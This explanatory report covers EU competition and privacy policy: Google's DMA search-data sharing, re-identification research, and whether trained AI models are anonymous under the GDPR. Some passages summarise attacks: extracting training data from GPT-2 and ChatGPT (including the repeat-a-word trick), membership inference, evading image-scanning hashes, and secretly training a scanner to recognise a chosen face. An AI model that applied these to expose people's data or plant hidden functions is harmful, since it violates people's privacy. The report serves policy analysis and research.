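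Protocol interoperability has moved faster. Article 6(7) of the DMA separately requires gatekeepers to let other companies' products work with their operating systems. The Commission has specified what Apple must do for nine iPhone connectivity features, and Apple now forwards notifications to other makers' watches in the EU if the user agrees. Because notifications may contain bank transactions or medical reminders, Apple's terms forbid developers to use them for advertising, profiling or training models, as Bologa explains.

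The European Commission's *Commission provides guidance to Google for AI interoperability on Android* (2026) announced a similar decision for Android phones on 16 July 2026. Users will be able to start a rival AI assistant by voice and have it carry out tasks in other apps, such as booking a taxi. These changes are due from July 2027.

### Google's search data

The hardest conflict between competition and privacy has arisen under Article 6(11). Google started selling search data to rivals in March 2024, when the duty began to apply, but hardly anyone bought it. Rijo (2026) describes why in *Google loses fight to strip 90%+ of unique queries*. Google released a query only if at least 30 signed-in users had typed exactly the same words in the previous 13 months. The data was on average four and a half months old when it arrived and gave no location more precise than a country. According to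 the European Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings*, Google's method removed 90 to 100 per cent of unique queries.

Those are the queries a small search engine most needs. It can learn from its own users what people want when they type "weather", but it may never have received a query like "gluten-free bakery Namur Sunday".

On 16 July 2026 the Commission adopted a second decision, which specifies how Google must share the data. The decision did not find a breach or impose a fine. Google must share queries, the results people saw, the positions of those results and what people clicked. It must do so at the speed it uses internally where that is technically feasible, but no sooner than seven days after the search. Each recipient can have access for up to five years.

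Google must first alter the data:

1. It removes usernames, internet addresses and exact times, and separates each search from the same person's other searches. This matters because a series of searches can identify someone. In 2006 AOL published users' searches under numbers instead of names, and reporters soon traced one of the numbers to a woman in Georgia.
2. It deletes unusually long queries and those containing rare terms, such as full names or passwords. The threshold is a word used by fewer than 50 people, as reported by Rijo (2026), in *Searches with words used by under 50 people won't reach Google rivals*.
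3. It makes details such as location less precise, or deletes records, until at least 1,000 users share the same combination of location, device type and language. The Commission says that 95 per cent of users will be in groups of at least 29,000.

The new dataset is more useful because the filter now targets rare words instead of rare queries. "Gluten-free bakery Namur Sunday" is a rare query made of common words, so Google's old filter would probably have removed it and the new one would probably let it through.

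The same change creates the privacy risk. The query "Pregnant astronomy student Leuven" is also made of common words, but it may describe only one or two people. The groups of 1,000 do not solve this, because they are based on location, device and language, not on what the person typed. A recipient would still have to guess that the student was searching about herself, but a fellow student might guess correctly.

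The Commission relies on contracts to reduce the remaining risk. Recipients must keep the data separate from their other data, must not try to identify anyone or pass the data on, and must be independently audited before receiving it and at least once a year afterwards. They also need an established search service or, if they are new, more than €50 million in investment. Providers of AI chatbots that search the web are eligible, but they may use the data only to improve search, not to train general-purpose AI models. This restriction resembles the distinction the advisers made in 2019 between access to data for competing in a related market and access for unrelated AI training.

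Google appealed against the decision in September 2026, saying that the Commission was forcing it to "share people's private search history without sufficient anonymization" (quoted in Schwartz, 2026, *Google Appeals European Commission's DMA Requirement To Share Search History Data*). "Search history" is a misleading description of separate queries that are not linked to users. Google has an obvious commercial reason to object, but its concern about anonymisation is not merely a pretext, and others share part of it.

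Talus (2026), who chairs the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national data protection authorities, had sent the Commission the Board's comments on a draft in May. The Board welcomed the technical measures, some of which the Commission had strengthened after earlier discussions. It insisted that contracts could deal only with the risk that remained after Google altered the data, and that this risk had to be insignificant in practice. It also warned that including AI chatbots could affect how recipients reuse the data and how someone might identify people from it. The Board said explicitly that its comments were not a general endorsement. Rijo (2026), in *EDPB's Google search data letter clashes with its own guidance, lawyer says*, reports that the Board called the click data highly unique, which makes it harder to hide one person among many.

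According to the final decision, technical measures play the prominent role, as the Board had asked. Whether they are strong enough is still in dispute. The Commission cites several rounds of testing by its own side and by Google. Woodway Assurance (2026) said in a press release of 18 November 2026 that the measures needed updating to make the privacy risk low. A successful attempt to identify people in the altered data would be much stronger evidence than either statement. The Commission credits internal and external privacy experts with helping to develop the measures but does not name them, so it is unknown whether de Montjoye took part.

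Even successful anonymisation will not remove all personal data, because Article 6(11) protects only the person who searches. If someone looks up the footballer Kylian Mbappé, his name can remain in the dataset, and the recipient has its own duties to him under the GDPR.

Recipients pay a price based on what sharing the data costs Google, plus a reasonable return, and Google itself reports both those costs and how much data its filters remove. DuckDuckGo, a rival search engine and likely customer, objects that its own handling of the data will face outside audits while Google's figures will not (Rijo, 2026, *Google faces no external audit on EU search data, DuckDuckGo says*). An inflated cost estimate or an overactive filter could make the new dataset as unattractive as the old one.

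Google has to start sharing in January 2027. The News International's *Google challenges EU ruling that could open its search services to rivals* (2026) reported that Google has asked the court to suspend the order during its appeal. There is no known ruling on that request. The Commission will review the measures every two years and can reopen the decision sooner if new tests reveal a weakness. Reopening it would protect later searches, but could not undo the identification of someone from data a rival had already received.

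## Anonymous data and AI models: his research and his advice to Commissioner Reynders

In his research before advising the Commission, de Montjoye often measured "unicity", the share of people in a dataset who can be singled out using a given number of known facts about them.

### Why removing names fails

In 2013 he and three co-authors published a study of 15 months of mobile-phone records from 1.5 million people in a small European country. The records had no names, only the antenna each phone had used and the hour. Four randomly chosen points, each a place and a time, were enough to single out 95 per cent of the people.

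De Montjoye, Laura Radaelli, Vivek Kumar Singh and Alex Pentland repeated the exercise in 2015 with three months of credit-card records from 1.1 million people and 10,000 shops. Knowing the shop and day of four purchases was enough to single out 90 per cent of the customers. Knowing the rough price of each purchase as well raised the risk of being singled out by 22 per cent on average.

A small example shows why this works. Suppose a bank replaces its customers' names with codes and publishes these payments:

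| Code | Monday | Wednesday | Friday |
|---|---|---|---|
| A17 | Pharmacy | Swimming pool | Toy shop |
| B52 | Pharmacy | Cinema | Fertility clinic |
| C08 | Pharmacy | Bookshop | Petrol station |
| D33 | Florist | Cinema | Supermarket |

Someone who saw a colleague in the pharmacy on Monday can narrow the colleague's record down to three. If the colleague also mentioned Wednesday's film, only B52 fits, and the onlooker learns about the fertility clinic. The bank published pseudonymised data, in which codes replace names, but the codes don't hide the pattern of payments.

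Real datasets have far more people, but there are also far more possible shopping histories over three months. With 10,000 shops and about 90 days, there are some 900,000 pairs of shop and day, and more than 10²² possible sets of four pairs.

Blurring the records gives only limited protection. In the phone data, uniqueness fell roughly with the tenth root of the resolution, so making the records ten times coarser would reduce it by only about a fifth. In the card data, the researchers merged shops into groups of 350 and dates into 15-day periods, and kept only approximate prices. Four points then singled out fewer than 15 per cent of customers, but ten points singled out more than 80 per cent.

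Singling out a record is not quite the same as naming someone. The researchers took the "known" points from the records themselves and did not try to identify real people. A real attacker would have to learn those points from another source, get them right and know that the person is in the data. In 2016 three other computer scientists, Sánchez, Martínez and Domingo-Ferrer, objected that well-established anonymisation methods could have protected the card records. De Montjoye and Pentland replied that their critics had tested those methods on an artificial dataset much simpler than real behaviour.

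Another objection is that a bigger population contains more people with similar movements. His group tried to answer it in 2021 in *The risk of re-identification remains high even in country-scale location datasets*. The researchers measured how fast unicity fell as their dataset grew from 900,000 to a million people, then extended that trend in a straight line. Because unicity falls more and more slowly as people are added, the line gives a lower bound. For 20 million people, they estimated that four points would single out at least 73 per cent and five points at least 90 per cent. The estimate assumes that people's movements are almost independent of one another, which is not true of couples or colleagues, though that may matter little in a whole country.

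The 2015 article also argued that US rules listing the identifiers to delete were plainly too weak for such data. It warned that the EU's approach could stop useful sharing, because a company might never be able to prove that nobody could identify a person. It called for regulators to measure the risk.

### Questions instead of copies

The 2019 report brought this problem into competition policy, where it matters whenever a rival needs data about many people at once. Crémer, de Montjoye and Schweitzer argued that traditional anonymisation fails for rich behavioural data. They preferred to leave the records where they are and let analysts either work on them in a controlled environment or query a system that returns only results.

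For these models of access, the advisers cited *On the privacy-conscientious use of mobile phone data* (de Montjoye, Gambs and colleagues, 2018), published that December, during his mandate. Its 21 authors include employees of Orange, Telenor and Vodafone, phone companies that hold such data and have an interest in being able to use it.

Suppose a city wants to know how many people commute between two districts. Its analyst sends the phone company a short program. The company checks the program, runs it on its own servers and returns a table of totals, perhaps after removing very small groups or adding random noise. The city learns that about 4,200 people make the trip, but it never receives any individual's record.

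The advisers argued that this kind of use could still count as anonymous under the GDPR. The phone company's records remain personal data, but there may be no reasonable way to link a table of totals to anyone in them.

The advisers acknowledged that the approach has limits, and de Montjoye's own group soon demonstrated that even totals can reveal information about individuals. Anyone who asks for the combined salary of 51 employees, and then for the combined salary of all but the newest, can subtract to find the newest employee's salary. In 2019 Gadotti, de Montjoye and three colleagues attacked Diffix, a commercial question-and-answer system that added noise to prevent this. In four real datasets they could infer a private attribute for at least 93 per cent of the people, with above 93 per cent accuracy, using a median of 304 questions per person. An authority that orders this kind of access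 therefore also has to decide who may ask questions, how often, and who checks.

The system also creates a competition problem if a dominant company runs it, because that company can see what its rivals are asking. Giving rivals a copy of the data avoids this, and the Commission chose to give them an altered copy in the Google search-data case.

### Whether a trained model is anonymous

A company can also take away results without the records by training an AI model on personal data and keeping only the model, which is a very large set of numbers. The advisers wrote in 2019 that a properly trained model can "usually be considered technically anonymous".

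By 2018, researchers had published papers on two ways in which this could fail, so the risk was foreseeable. One is a membership inference attack, in which someone with access to a model works out whether a particular record was in its training data. That alone can be sensitive, for example if everyone in the training data was a patient at an HIV clinic. The other is memorisation, where a model reproduces parts of its training data word for word.

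Memorisation proved to be a serious problem in language models. In 2020 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues extracted hundreds of passages of training data from GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, including some with people's names and phone numbers. In 2023 Milad Nasr and colleagues spent about $200 on queries to ChatGPT and recovered more than 10,000 passages of training data, partly by asking it to repeat a single word forever.

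The evidence on membership inference is more favourable to the 2019 statement. *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) reports the most thorough test. De Montjoye is one of its 16 authors, half of whom worked at Google DeepMind. They used a strong attack in which the attacker trains some "reference models" with the record in question and others without it. If the target model responds to the record like the models trained with it, the record was probably in the target's training data.

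The team trained more than 4,000 models with between 10 million and 1 billion parameters, and used 128 reference models in each main attack. They scored the attacks by AUC, the chance that an attack ranks a random record from the training data above a random record from outside it, where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing and 1 is a perfect score. When the models were trained on each text once, as is common in large training runs, the best attack scored 0.699, against a model with 85 million parameters. The score for the largest model was 0.553.

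When Hayes and colleagues trained a 44-million-parameter model once on a full dataset, they got an AUC of 0.620. Training the same model twice on half the data raised the AUC to 0.744. A hospital that trains a small model repeatedly on a few thousand patient files is in a much worse position than a laboratory that trains one once on a large part of the web.

The paper also corrected some earlier results. Several groups, including de Montjoye's, had reported scores of around 0.8 for simpler attacks on language models. But the texts outside the training data were often newer than those inside it, so an attack could score well by using clues to a text's date, such as a mention of a recent election, with little need for the model. In fairer tests, many of these attacks did little better than guessing.

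This does not show that the models are safe, for two reasons. An average is a poor measure of the risk to the most exposed person, and the law protects each person. Hayes and colleagues also found no correlation between how easily they could detect that a text was in the training data and how easily they could extract it, so a developer that tests for one risk cannot assume it has dealt with the other.

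On the other hand, training 128 reference models for a large commercial system would cost more than almost any outsider could pay. The cost matters legally because whether data is anonymous under the GDPR depends on the means people are reasonably likely to use to identify someone.

The 2019 statement also depends on what "properly" means. In its strictest sense it could mean differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much one person's record can affect the result. With a privacy setting of ε, adding or removing one record can change the probability of any outcome by a factor of at most e^ε. An attacker who starts with even odds that someone is in the data can therefore become at most e^ε / (1 + e^ε) certain of it. That limit is 73 per cent when ε is 1, but more than 99.9 per cent when ε is 8. Small values protect people well but usually make the model less accurate, and most large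 language models have been trained without this guarantee.

The advisers' statement describes fairly accurately what an outsider can learn about a typical record from a large model trained on each text once, but it was too generous as a presumption for regulators.

### Anonymous for whom?

The European Data Protection Board took a stricter position on 17 December 2024 in its Opinion 28/2024, which the Irish data protection authority had requested. The Board said that a model trained on personal data is not always anonymous and that authorities must decide case by case. The developer has to show that, for everyone in the training data, there is an insignificant risk that someone could extract their personal data from the model itself or obtain it through queries, even by accident. Evidence can include tests against membership inference and memorisation.

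The standard for treating a model as anonymous therefore changed from "usually" to "only if you can show it". Hamburg's data protection authority had taken a different view in July 2024, when it argued that large language models do not store personal data at all. Whether a model is anonymous has large consequences, because the Board accepted that if a developer trains a model unlawfully but makes it truly anonymous, the GDPR does not apply to the model's later use.

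In *EDPS v SRB*, decided on 4 September 2025, the Court of Justice considered the more general question of whose knowledge determines whether data is personal. The Single Resolution Board, an EU agency that handles failing banks, had collected comments from shareholders and creditors of Banco Popular. It replaced their names with codes and sent some of the comments to the consultancy Deloitte, but kept the key that linked codes to names. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees EU institutions, objected that the agency had not told the shareholders and creditors about Deloitte.

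The Court held that pseudonymised data is not always personal data for everyone who holds it. The comments might not be personal data for Deloitte if it had no reasonable means of finding out who wrote them. They were still personal data for the agency, which had to tell people in advance who would receive them. The case arose under the data protection rules for EU institutions, but these define personal data as the GDPR does.

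This fits the advisers' 2019 argument that an analyst's use of data can be anonymous even when the company's records are not. Coded behavioural data may still be unsafe to hand over, because a recipient without the key can search it for four known points about a person. The phone and card studies suggest that this would often identify the person. Coded location records would probably remain personal data for any company that could reasonably learn where a few of those people had been.

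The Commission wants to write a version of the Court's approach into the GDPR. Under its Digital Omnibus proposal of 19 November 2025, information would not be personal data for an organisation that cannot reasonably identify the person, even if a later recipient could. Kremer, writing for the consultancy Publyon, described this as part of an effort to clarify what counts as personal data and reduce obstacles to innovation. In February 2026, the Board and the EDPS urged legislators to reject the new definition, which they thought went well beyond the judgment. Given the re-identification research, the part about later recipients is the most worrying, since a company that receives the records may easily identify people whom the previous holder could not.

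The proposal would also confirm that developers may rely on their "legitimate interests" as a legal ground for using personal data to train AI. EAIF (2026), a network of European AI associations, argued in March that this creates no exemption, because developers would still have to weigh those interests against people's rights and let people object. It was less happy with the rules on sensitive data, such as health information, because developers would have to find and remove such data, and searching for it is itself a form of processing.

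The proposal was then still before the Parliament and the Council, and no adopted version is known as of December 2026. Until a version is adopted, the Court's reading of the existing definition applies.

### The Reynders post

The exact dates of de Montjoye's post under Didier Reynders are not known, but it cannot have begun before Reynders took office in December 2019. A summer 2024 version of the European Commission's *Role of special advisers* lists the advisers appointed from April of that year, none of whom worked for Reynders. De Montjoye's post had therefore probably ended by 31 March 2024, although his speaker biography for CPDP, an annual privacy conference in Brussels, still described it as current that November.

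De Montjoye's title, special adviser on AI and data protection, does not show which laws he worked on. Reynders was responsible for the GDPR and for a proposed directive on liability for harm caused by AI, which the Commission later withdrew. The AI Act came mainly from another part of the Commission, under Thierry Breton. Reynders also had permanent staff for these subjects. A European Commission page on his private office lists Bruno Gencarelli as responsible for data protection and, with a colleague, for AI.

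No advice from de Montjoye to Reynders is known to be public, so it is unclear what he recommended on the AI Act, the GDPR or anything else. The 2019 report doesn't show this either, because he co-wrote it for Vestager.

He published his work in those years as a researcher. In April 2020 he and members of his group set out eight privacy questions to ask about COVID-19 contact-tracing apps. They also studied client-side scanning, in which a phone checks pictures for illegal content before sending them. Client-side scanning became a major political issue in May 2022, when the Commission proposed a law that could require messaging services to detect child sexual abuse material. Ylva Johansson, the home affairs commissioner, led that proposal, not Reynders.

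Many scanning systems reduce each picture to a short fingerprint and compare it with the fingerprints of known illegal images. In 2022 Shubham Jain, Ana-Maria Crețu and de Montjoye showed that slight changes could get more than 99.9 per cent of their test images past such systems while keeping the content recognisable. Looser matching would make evasion harder, but they estimated that it would probably flag over a billion images a day. In a second paper, they and Antoine Cully showed that a developer could secretly train such a system to also recognise a chosen person's face.

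These findings are evidence against the technical reliability of scanning, and opponents of the law could cite them. We cannot tell from the findings what de Montjoye said to Reynders, or whether the two ever discussed the subject.

### The Belgian data protection authority

CPDP also describes him as a "Parliament-appointed expert" to the Belgian authority. This probably means he had a seat in its knowledge centre, which gives opinions on draft laws. The Belgian Chamber of Representatives' *Benoeming van de leden van de Gegevensbeschermingsautoriteit* (2019) lists him as one of seven French-speaking candidates for the centre. The Chamber appoints the centre's six ordinary members for six years, and the terms that began in 2019 ran until 3 April 2025, according to its *Benoeming van een Franstalig lid van het kenniscentrum van de Gegevensbeschermingsautoriteit* (2023). The members adopt opinions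 together, so even if his seat were confirmed, none of those opinions could be attributed to him alone.

He later received a lesser role as one of 18 outside experts on a reserve list for Belgium's data protection authority, which the Chamber's justice committee unanimously approved on 11 June 2025 (Belgian Chamber of Representatives, *Gegevensbeschermingsautoriteit*, 2025). The authority can call on these experts for one-off tasks when its own staff lack the knowledge. They act in a personal capacity and cannot represent or bind the authority. The list is valid for two years, so it overlaps with his job as Chief Technology Officer at DG COMP, but he is not known to have carried out any task under it.
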